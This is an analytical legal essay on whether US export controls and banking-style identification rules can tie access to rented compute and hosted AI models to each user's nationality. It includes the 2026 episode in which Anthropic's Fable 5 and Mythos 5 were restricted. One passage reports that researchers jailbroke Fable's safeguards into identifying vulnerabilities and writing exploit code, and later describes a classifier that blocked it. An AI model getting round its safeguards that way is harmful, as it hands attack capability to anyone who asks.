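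Two sections of the PATRIOT Act deal with the risk. Under section 312 and the Treasury's rules for it, an American bank must take extra care with certain foreign banks, such as those with offshore licences. If one of them has a payable-through account, the American bank must find out from it who has authority to direct transactions through the account. If the Treasury finds that a foreign bank or country is a primary money laundering concern, section 311 lets it order American banks to identify every customer allowed to use a related payable-through account, along with that customer's representatives.

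This is the closest banking comes to a duty to identify users. It applies where the risk is high, and the foreign bank, as account holder, supplies the names. But the depositor uses the account for his own purposes, while an employee uses her company's account for company purposes. The comparison therefore suits a reseller's clients, or the outside collaborator in case C, much better than the engineer in case A. It suits the contractor in case B only if he starts working for somebody else.

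Executive Order 13984 gives the Commerce Secretary a power similar to the one in section 311. If a foreign country or person is a significant source of cyberattacks from rented American servers, the Secretary may prohibit or set conditions on accounts for the foreign persons concerned. The order does not separately authorize the Secretary to demand the names of everyone allowed to use an account. A Secretary might try to require those names as a condition, but only for accounts the order already covers.

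### Money and models

Most of the objections banks raised in 2002 apply at least as strongly to cloud accounts. A company may let a dozen people sign cheques but have hundreds or thousands of cloud logins, some of them used by programs. The list of users changes constantly, and the employer knows the people on it but the provider has never met them. Anyone who has an access key can use it, as with a card number.

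A company has less reason to watch who uses its rented compute than who signs on its bank account, at least where the danger is to national security and not to its own trade secrets. A signatory can move the company's own money, so the company has strong reason to be careful about whom it lets sign, and it will see any loss on its statement. A user who copies a trained model leaves the original in place and the cloud bill looks normal, so the company may not notice. If the copy ends up in a foreign weapons programme, most of the harm falls on other people.

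A fair objection is that money laundering is not theft from the account holder either. The account holder is often complicit and the harm falls on the public, yet regulators still left signatories out of the identification rules. They therefore cannot have been relying only on the account holder's self-interest as a safeguard.

Banks also watch the payments. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance Customer Identification* describes customer identification as only one part of a bank's defences, along with reporting suspicious activity. Every payment has an amount and normally a named recipient, and the bank can check that name against a sanctions list even if it does not know who the signatory is. A file that leaves a data centre goes to a network address, which may belong to another cloud company, and the provider has usually promised not to look inside the file. The abuse-detection programmes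 that BIS would have accepted in place of identity checks do not make up for this. Their warning signs include suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity and reports of fraud, and an engineer who uses a valid login to copy her employer's model might show none of them.

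## What is a deemed export, and does using a rented chip count as one?

Under the deemed-export rule, an American company can export something without sending it abroad. If a chip designer in Seattle shows a controlled drawing to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule governs what a foreign person learns, and someone who runs a calculation on a rented chip does not usually learn how to make one. This limits the rule's use for checking the users of rented compute, even though it depends on an individual's nationality, while customer-identification rules mostly stop at the account holder.

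### What the rule covers

The definition of a deemed export in part 734 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, covers only "technology" and source code. "Technology" here means information, not equipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023) summarises it as what somebody needs to know to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. A drawing of a chip's circuits or an unpublished manual for installing the chip can be technology, but the chip itself cannot.

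Source code is the form of a program that programmers write and read. The definition excludes object code, the form that a computer runs. So a foreign engineer in the United States can run a controlled program without a deemed export occurring, provided she cannot read its source code.

A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with them in speech or writing. This can include a conversation over lunch, but probably not a tour past locked server cabinets.

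Foreign persons include more than employees on work visas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* mention tourists, students, sailors and diplomats. A release to a foreign person counts as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In one of the bureau's examples, an Indian national who becomes a British citizen counts as British, even if they remain an Indian citizen. By the same reasoning, a Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident of Canada before moving to Seattle would count as Canadian.

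The State Department's rules for military technology are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A passport alone would not be enough to apply either test, because it may not show permanent residency elsewhere or which of two citizenships the person acquired first.

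A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's country would need one, so it is not an offence in itself. The exporter has to find the technology's classification on the Commerce Control List, establish the person's nationality and check whether that combination requires a licence. For example, sharing a drawing with a Chinese colleague might require a licence even if sharing it with a British colleague would not.

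Published information is outside the EAR, and so is technology or software from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely and have not agreed to restrict for proprietary or national-security reasons. A professor can therefore discuss her unpublished findings with a Chinese doctoral student or send a draft paper to a foreign co-author. But the exclusion does not cover everything that goes into the research, so if a chip company lends her a controlled design for her experiments, the design stays under the EAR. The results also come under the EAR if the university decides to keep them secret so that it can sell them.

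### Employees of other nationalities

A parallel rule applies abroad. If a firm in Toronto shows controlled American technology to its Iranian engineer, it has made a deemed reexport to Iran. An international company could need many licences under this rule, so section 734.20 of the EAR lists releases that do not count as deemed reexports. The section took effect in September 2016 and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Reexport Guidance*, codified advice the bureau had posted in 2013.

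One exemption covers employees whose own country could have received the technology without a licence, and others depend on the job. A foreign firm that may lawfully hold the technology can share it with permanent and regular employees who are nationals only of countries in Group A:5, mostly close American allies, if it does so in one of those countries or in the United States. For employees from elsewhere, the firm must have effective procedures against diversion and meet one of six further conditions. One of these is to screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel, a home or a salary there, keep records of the screening, and have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the section, nationality does not in itself bar access, but an employee's current ties to an embargoed country create a presumption of risk.

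A contractor can count as a firm's permanent and regular employee if he has a long-term contract, works full time and only for the firm, follows its direction, works where it tells him to, and signs a non-disclosure certification. Someone like the contractor in case B would lose this status if he took on a second client.

Similarly, when BIS licenses a company to receive technology, the licence also covers permanent and regular employees of other nationalities at the licensed site, unless BIS attaches a condition that excludes some countries. In an opinion reproduced in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, BIS confirmed that a foreign parent company's licence also covered the parent's employees on temporary assignment at its American subsidiary. The subsidiary did not need separate deemed-export licences for them, though any technology outside the existing licence would need new authorisation.

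So even where export law takes individuals into account, BIS often approves the organisation and relies on it to take responsibility for its staff. This does not help the employer in case A, because an American company needs no licence to hold its own technology in the United States, so it has none that could extend to its Chinese engineer.

### Passwords and keys

Under section 734.19, anyone who would need a licence to transfer technology or software to a person also needs one to give that person "access information", if they know that this will lead to an unauthorised release. Latham & Watkins notes that access information can be a password, a decryption key or even the location of a file. The definition of release also covers people who use access information to release technology to themselves, so both the lender and the borrower of a password can break the rule.

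A related exception covers encrypted data. Sending unclassified technology abroad, or storing it there, is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. The export takes place when a foreign person gets the key. The exception is more useful to a company that backs up its files overseas than to one that trains models there, because a chip generally has to process data unencrypted.

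### Using a chip without learning how it works

A GPU is a commodity in export law, meaning a physical article, and the deemed export rule does not cover commodities. If the Chinese engineer in case A touched a GPU in a Virginia data centre, nobody would have exported it to China. She has even less contact with a GPU she rents, because she only sends in code and data and gets back the results. She may learn the chip's speed and memory size, which Nvidia advertises, but not how its circuits are laid out or how the factory made it.

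Section 734.19 comes closer to covering use. Since December 2024, it has put software licence keys, which let people use software or hardware, under the same controls as the software or hardware they unlock. A very literal reader might call a cloud login a key, since it also lets somebody use hardware, but BIS does not seem to have read the provision that way. In March 2026 Latham & Watkins still described remote access from countries like China as generally unrestricted, and a sponsor of the bill to control such access argued that BIS had no power to require a licence for it.

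The outcome in cases A, B and C depends largely on the files in the account. Suppose first that the account holds only the user's own data, none of it controlled, and consider only the rules on exporting and releasing technology. In case A, the engineer trains a model on her employer's clinical data. Nobody shows her any controlled technology, so there is no deemed export, although her employer could not ship the same GPU to China without a licence. In case B, the contractor does the same work from Shanghai. The deemed-export rule cannot apply to him because he is outside the United States. His case depends on whether anything controlled crosses the border, and nothing does if his results, like his data, are uncontrolled. The same is true of the collaborator in case C, although sanctions law may still forbid the university to serve him if he is in Tehran.

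Suppose the account also holds designs for a specialised chip, and sending them to China requires a licence under a control that covers deemed exports. If the engineer in case A opens the design files at her desk in Seattle, her employer is deemed to have exported them to China and should have had a licence first. If her login cannot open them, the designs have not been released to her. If an administrator gives her the password knowing that she will read the designs, the administrator needs the same licence as for giving her the designs directly.

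In case B, the contractor who opens the files in Shanghai receives technology that has left the country. This is an ordinary export to China, and it would be one even if the contractor were American. Encrypting the connection would not change this, because the company has given him the means to read the files. His nationality would matter if he instead read them at the company's office in Chicago.

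Case C depends on the collaborator's location and nationality and on how the university got the designs. If he is a Canadian in Toronto, opening the designs is an export to Canada, which may not need a licence. If he is an Iranian citizen in Toronto, it may also be a deemed reexport to Iran. The EAR do not apply to the designs if they came out of the joint research and the team intends to publish them. If a company lent them to the professor in confidence, they are subject to the EAR, and she should not share her password with a colleague who could not lawfully receive them.

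In all three cases, the outcome depends on the design files, which would raise the same problems on an old office server with no GPU. A rule based on controlled files will therefore not cover a user who brings only his own data, however many chips he uses.

### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS applied this distinction to cloud computing well before Chinese companies renting GPUs became a concern. In January 2009, it answered five questions from a company about renting out computing capacity (Bureau of Industry and Security 2009). The company had explained that customers stored data or ran preset programs on their own data, and that the provider could not see what they were running.

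BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity is a service not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer. The provider would still need to consider the EAR if it sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals or instructions for using the system. A company that rents out GPUs might therefore export technology if its engineers coach a foreign customer on unpublished details of running a large cluster.

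The company also asked whether it became an exporter when a user downloaded data from the cloud. BIS thought it did not. An exporter under the EAR is a person in the United States who controls the sending of an item abroad and has the main interest in the transaction. A user who downloads data gets the main benefit, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as agent for a foreign party. But BIS assumed that the user was abroad, and a person abroad cannot be the exporter either, so it is unclear who is. Nixon Peabody expected the government to hold an American company responsible if it uploaded controlled data and a third party in India downloaded it.

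The last question was whether the provider must inquire about the nationality of "the customer (or user)". BIS said it need not, because the service is not subject to the EAR. BIS also discussed a separate rule that restricts how Americans may help with weapons, including through services that the EAR otherwise do not cover. An American needs a licence for work that he knows will directly assist missile development in or by certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. A provider that knows a user will be involved in certain missile activities should consider the user's location. It still need not ask about nationality, since the missile rule covers activities in or by the listed countries and not their citizens living elsewhere.

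BIS did not distinguish between the account holder and the actual user, and did not need to, because it did not require anyone to ask about the nationality of either.

Under the opinion, as DeButts (2014) summarised it, a provider does not have to police activity on its servers but is still responsible for what it knows. Given the EAR's broad definition of knowledge, a provider that receives a plain warning about a missile programme cannot ignore it. But a provider that collects details about users and their projects may learn things it then has to act on, while one that asks nothing mostly avoids this. The range of relevant knowledge has also grown since 2009, because the EAR's restrictions on Americans' activities now extend to nuclear explosives and to certain military-intelligence users and uses.

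Sanctions also limit whom a provider may serve. BIS warned the company that it might need a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, to serve certain places or persons. A provider could therefore comply with the EAR and still break the law by serving a user in Iran. Braverman and Wong (2013), in *Cloud Computing*, advised providers to guard against use from sanctioned countries and to ban it in their terms of service.

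BIS also limited the opinion to the facts it was given. A provider that sees nothing of its customers' work is in a different position from one whose staff help plan a training run on thousands of GPUs. Latham & Watkins describes all of BIS's cloud opinions as fact-specific and notes that they cover the duties of providers, not of their customers.

In January 2011, BIS decided that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for its foreign IT administrators, who could see customers' controlled data while maintaining its systems. According to Braverman and Wong, BIS reasoned from the 2009 opinion that a provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, so it does not make a deemed export when its own administrators see the data.

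This result is odd because a foreign person in the United States may read controlled technology, which is what the deemed-export rule is about, yet his employer doesn't have to get a licence. Nixon Peabody reported that others in the field thought the conclusion conflicted with the concept of a deemed export. Burns (2011) pointed out that the same problem applies to the internet generally, since foreign network administrators could inspect controlled data as it passes through their servers.

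BIS did not say who was responsible for the release. Braverman and Wong concluded by elimination that it was the customer, since the provider was not the exporter and the administrator could not export to himself. They advised customers to get a written commitment that the provider's foreign employees would not have access to controlled data. Nixon Peabody gave similar advice but warned that such a contract would not move liability to the provider. Braverman and Wong's argument is weaker now because the EAR's current definition of release includes causing a release to oneself. An administrator who opens a customer's controlled file without authorisation might therefore be liable himself.

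The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with people abroad who run an application on an American server without downloading it. BIS found that no software was exported, because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back while the program stays on the server. This held even for certain encryption programs that would ordinarily need a licence for some foreign government users. BIS added that technology might still be exported, for instance if the processed data contained controlled information.

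Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* calls this view literalist, because the foreigner uses the program just as if it were on his own hard drive, apart from a possible delay. The same objection applies to chips, since a company in Shanghai that rents a GPU in Virginia gets nearly everything it would want from owning one. But BIS was interpreting a definition of export based on sending and revealing things. Its answer is hard to fault under that definition, and restricting remote use required a different kind of rule.

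### The exemption in the chip rules

When BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it also restricted the related technology and software. It excluded deemed exports and deemed reexports from the new licence requirement, so an American company did not need a licence under that requirement to show the technology or software to a Chinese employee in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) widened the chip controls and kept the exclusion. Two entries on the control list, covering technology and software for computers with advanced chips, had also carried separate national-security controls to which the exclusion did not apply. BIS called this an oversight, and the rule removed the relevant items from those controls.

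The exclusion is not complete. According to the National Law Review's summary of guidance on the 2022 rule, separate anti-terrorism controls still apply to deemed exports, so an employer would need a licence to show the technology to a national of Iran, North Korea or Syria. BIS also did not exempt every kind of chip technology it controlled later. Berkeley Lab describes a September 2024 rule that let foreign employees and contractors already in their jobs keep using newly controlled technology. This allowance implies that some new employees would need a licence.

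The Commerce Department's inspector general reported the reason for the exclusion after reviewing the 2022 decision, shortly before BIS published the second rule. BIS and the other agencies involved had concluded that licensing could harm American companies' innovation and technological leadership, which the export control statute requires the government to consider. BIS also told the inspector general that it relied partly on companies' own systems for tracking what foreign employees could see, since a leak could ruin a company or lead to prosecution.

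The inspector general warned in the alert that the exclusion could let chip technology reach China's military and that BIS did not check whether the companies' systems worked. The inspector general recommended that BIS consider a plan to reduce the risk. BIS kept the exclusion but asked the public what would happen if it required licences, how companies protected their technology and what part foreign employees played in keeping the United States ahead.

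Under the 2023 rule, if the files in case A were designs for an advanced AI chip, the employer could show them to its Chinese engineer in Seattle without a licence. Sending them to the contractor in Shanghai would require a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. This makes the deemed-export rule an awkward precedent for checking the nationality of everyone who uses rented compute. BIS chose not to require a licence before a Chinese employee learned how the chip works, so requiring one before she ran a job on it would be stricter.

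The rules should arguably be stricter for using chips than for seeing a chip design, because a design is of little value without a factory that can make the chip, while rented chips can train a model immediately. This is a good argument for controlling what a foreign company or government may rent. It is much weaker for the engineer in case A, because the model she trains belongs to her American employer. If she copied the model and sent it to China, the harm would come from the copying, and a licence to use the chip would not prevent it.

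## What happened when access to computing was restricted by the user's nationality?

The deemed-export rule restricts what people may learn, but the US government has also tried to restrict who may use a computer based on their nationality. It did this with a rule on exported computers in the 2000s and with an order on two AI models that lasted 18 days in June 2026. Both restrictions were hard to apply once many people shared the same machines.

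### Exported computers

American exporters need a licence to send powerful computers to some countries. They can skip the application if they meet the conditions of License Exception APP (short for "adjusted peak performance", a measure of a computer's speed). In 2006 the exception let exporters ship computers of any speed to most of the world, including Germany, Brazil and Singapore. China, Russia, India and Israel were among the countries that could not receive computers under it.

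The April 2006 text of a US export license exception, the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 740.7 Computers (APP)*, barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using eligible computers and software "either physically or computationally". If an American company had shipped a computer to a German university under the exception, an Iranian researcher there could not use it, whether in the computer room or by logging in from home. The ban applied whether or not she could learn how the machine worked. A separate sentence barred the release of technology and source code to the same nationals, so the rule restricted using a computer and learning about it separately. The clause mentioned only nationality, so a Sudanese engineer who had lived in Munich for twenty years would presumably still have been barred.

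Certain commercial buyers had more freedom. The rule forbade them only to give the listed nationals "user-accessible programmability", which presumably meant the ability to write and run their own programs. For example, a Syrian clerk at a Frankfurt insurance company could look up claims on the firm's computer but could not run her own code on it. This distinction was sensible because looking up claims is little use for weapons research. It would not help a company that rents out AI chips much, because IaaS customers pay to run their own software.

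The section required exporters to tell buyers about the limits on passing the computer to someone else, but not about the access clause. It also set out no procedure for establishing a user's nationality.

In late 2008, a company asked BIS how the clause applied to cloud computing. The company explained that cloud software assigns work to whatever machines are free, so nobody could determine whether a particular user was on a computer shipped under the exception. BIS replied in the fourth answer of its January 2009 opinion, which also classed renting out computing capacity as a service outside the EAR.

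The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still applied the access limits to cloud providers that had received a computer under the exception, or under a licence with similar conditions. But BIS had intended the limits for individual systems where somebody could identify who had access. They were "impractical" in a cloud because they could also affect machines that BIS had never made subject to them. BIS concluded that the clause did not apply where a user might be on any of several machines and nobody could tell which.

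BIS's difficulty was with identifying the machine. It did not find that providers were unable to learn a user's nationality. A provider could have complied by barring the listed nationals from its entire cloud, but BIS evidently thought this went too far. The reasoning does not fit large AI rentals very well, because a customer that rents thousands of GPUs for weeks will often have particular machines reserved for it, and the provider knows which ones. If the clause had survived, it might well have applied to such a rental.

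By 1 January 2012, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had removed the access clause. That year's edition of the federal code has the word "Reserved" in its place but keeps the ban on releasing technology and source code to nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. BIS had amended the section five times since the opinion, between June 2010 and November 2011. It most likely dropped the clause in a rule of 24 June 2011, published in the Federal Register as *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011), whose full title mentions revisions to the exception. In the rule's summary, BIS links those revisions to a higher speed threshold that governments had agreed internationally, which would not by itself explain dropping the clause. The reason remains unclear, although the clause had been of limited use since BIS exempted shared systems from it.

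### The letter of 12 June 2026

The restriction of June 2026 was much broader. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable, which had strong safeguards against such use, went to the general public, while Mythos, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Customers used both over a network and never received the model's weights.

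Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with the company says Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had heard nothing before about a national security threat.

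At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its central sentence, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to have a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

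The sentence combined tests of location and nationality. Read literally, it covered an American using Fable in Paris, because Paris is a destination, although Anthropic described the order as covering only foreign nationals. Inside the United States, it covered a British engineer on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card. It also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, as the company noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

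### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the company had to rely on an email address, an IP address and a registration form that did not ask about nationality. An IP address roughly indicates where a person is, but a commercial virtual private network easily disguises it. Even an accurate location would not have distinguished an American in San Francisco from a foreign colleague in the same office.

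Business customers made users' nationality harder to check. An employer might hold the account while hundreds of its staff used the model, and some customers built their own products on it and served people Anthropic had never dealt with. Anthropic also offered Fable through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, so another company could stand between it and the customer. Anthropic had presumably seen identity papers only for its own workforce. But Rozenshtein warned that restricting that group might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

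With several months' notice, Anthropic could have asked individuals for documents and corporate customers to vouch for their staff. Employers check immigration papers routinely, so R Street overstates the problem when it argues that the deemed-export provision made compliance completely impossible. But Anthropic could not check hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening. Because the criminal penalties applied only to giving prohibited users access, it had a strong reason to cut off Americans too.

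The shutdown also affected people the US government wanted to have access. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the main government bodies that test advanced models, lost access to both models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position and asking for the restrictions to end.

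R Street also criticizes the directive for not preventing an American from putting questions to the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. This weakness would have remained even if Anthropic had known every user's nationality. The shell company in case D could exploit it by hiring Americans to run its jobs.

### The legal basis and the objections

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for transactions that did not need one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor exports to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

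The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

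Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. But a power aimed at Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously support a licence requirement for a Canadian programmer. The firm knows of no precedent for using this power against every foreign person regardless of country.

A more basic objection is that letting somebody use a model may not be an export. Mayer Brown points out that the letter conflicts with BIS's three cloud opinions, which remain on the bureau's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* bases this argument on the definition of "release". A user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access to technology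 is not one. If using Fable involves no release, Commerce had no authority under the deemed-export rule to bar foreign nationals in the United States from using it.

The essay expects Commerce to reply that distillation can give a foreign laboratory some of a model's abilities without the weights. It answers with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. This is a fair reading of the rule, but it understates the practical problem. Reconstructing source code is slow and inefficient, whereas Anthropic itself had accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through millions of exchanges.

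Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal framework at least plausible. He distinguishes the weights, the model's answers and access to the model as a whole. The weights fit export law best, but because they stay on the company's servers, controlling them would affect only its foreign employees. Some answers might themselves count as technology if they contained information necessary for developing a controlled cyberweapon. A ban on all access would go further, and Commerce would have to defend it as a precaution by showing that the safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any category of answer, and that answers nobody has yet requested are at most potential access.

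The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked an exemption for widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, because if users receive no part of the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives a reason why officials would stretch the law in this way. A hosted model gives users abroad access to a capability while the technology stays at home, so rules on possession do little for a government worried about the capability. That is a good reason for Congress to write a new law, but it does not show that the old one already covered access. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, and several critics took this as a sign that BIS did not yet have that power.

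### BIS answers Congress

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick how Commerce had reached its decision. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that they understood the 2018 act to require before it named an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what would persuade the department to lift the requirement.

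Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the action in July at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was necessary. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not sign off on "is informed" letters. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the reports, but he denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, was responsible for the technical assessment.

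That centre's later findings only partly support the defence. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. The reported technique therefore probably did not give anyone a new means of attack, but the government may have been worried about what a better jailbreak would reveal.

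Members of both parties pressed Kessler about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be scrutinising the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He also said AI companies now know that BIS has tools to limit their models if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's June order on AI. In S&P Global's account, he did not say whether using a hosted model is an export.

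### Approving employers instead of users

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees", or to its own foreign employees. Fable stayed under the original restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies.

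Two weeks after treating every foreign person as an export destination, Commerce went back to approving organisations and relying on them to take responsibility for their staff, much as BIS does when a company's licence covers its regular employees. Anthropic did not have to find out anyone's nationality. Access depended on the employer, so an Iranian or Chinese engineer at a listed company could use Mythos, while a British engineer at an unlisted one could not.

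If the employer in case A had been on the list, its engineer could have used the model. It is less certain that the contractor in case B could have, because the published exemption covers employees and does not mention contractors, although some other provisions of the EAR treat certain long-term contractors as employees. The collaborator in case C works for a different institution, so the exemption would not have applied even if the university had been on the list. The shell company in case D would have had little chance of getting on the list, since the government selected the organisations itself. Government selection works for a hundred well-known institutions but would be much harder for the whole customer base of a large cloud company.

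According to Semafor, American officials feared that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with overly close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. In a statement carried by Fortune, an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company. If the worry was real, officials needed to know who owned or influenced the partner, and its employees' nationalities would have been a poor guide to that.

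Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his announcement that exports, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

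None of the published conditions required Anthropic to check its users' nationality. The technical remedy was a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often, regardless of who made them. The classifier suited the problem better than the original order did, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

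### The lawsuit from a customer with Canadian staff

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. The arrangement closely resembles case B, except that the users were in Canada, a close US ally.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to request an injunction in the meantime. The company called the harm "existential", saying AI was advancing too fast for it ever to catch up after a suspension.

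Better identity checks would have done little for Legion. If Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users on the first evening, Legion's American staff would have kept Fable, but its Canadian developers would still have needed a licence because the order covered them. Poor information about users explains only why people outside the order's scope also lost access.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces the threat of arbitrary disruption. No court ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export, so the case did not settle whether the government has the power it claimed.

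### How far the comparison with rented chips holds

A user of Fable could ask questions of a finished model but could not train their own on the chips behind it. Someone who rents those chips can, which may justify stricter checks. Sorting users by nationality should also be easier, because a company that rents thousands of GPUs negotiates a contract, has an administrator who creates logins, and keeps employment records on the people who hold them. Checking a few hundred engineers is a much smaller task than checking hundreds of millions of consumers. Given notice, the company could limit access to people who met a nationality rule, or at least state that it had.

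This is less true of a customer who opens a cloud account in a few minutes with a card and a phone number. The provider knows roughly what Anthropic knew, and an order with immediate effect would probably have the same result. The provider would have to cut off whole accounts, including American ones, or risk penalties for users it could not identify. A long lead time and a threshold that exempted small rentals would avoid much of this.

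The law firm Greenberg Traurig expected account holders to take on some of the checking. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised both AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Anthropic's own changes that summer were more limited. From 8 July, the terms described in its *Summary of changes to our Privacy Policy* (2026) cover identity verification data, but only for consumer accounts, not business or developer accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that an Anthropic employee described the verification policy as unrelated to Fable or Mythos. The new terms would not have covered Legion's developers, who worked through a company's account.

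## Do the remote-access controls of 2026 look at the company or the person?

The Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic's models depended on each user's nationality. Its next rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on the nationality of the people who log in. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would let Commerce control access by any foreign person, including an individual engineer.

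### What the November rule requires

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It controls a chip's shipment according to the work the chip will do after it arrives, rather than treating the chip's rental as an export. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when they have "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give significant computing power, directly or indirectly, "to or for" an entity headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The same applies if the entity's ultimate parent company is headquartered there. BIS will review applications case by case.

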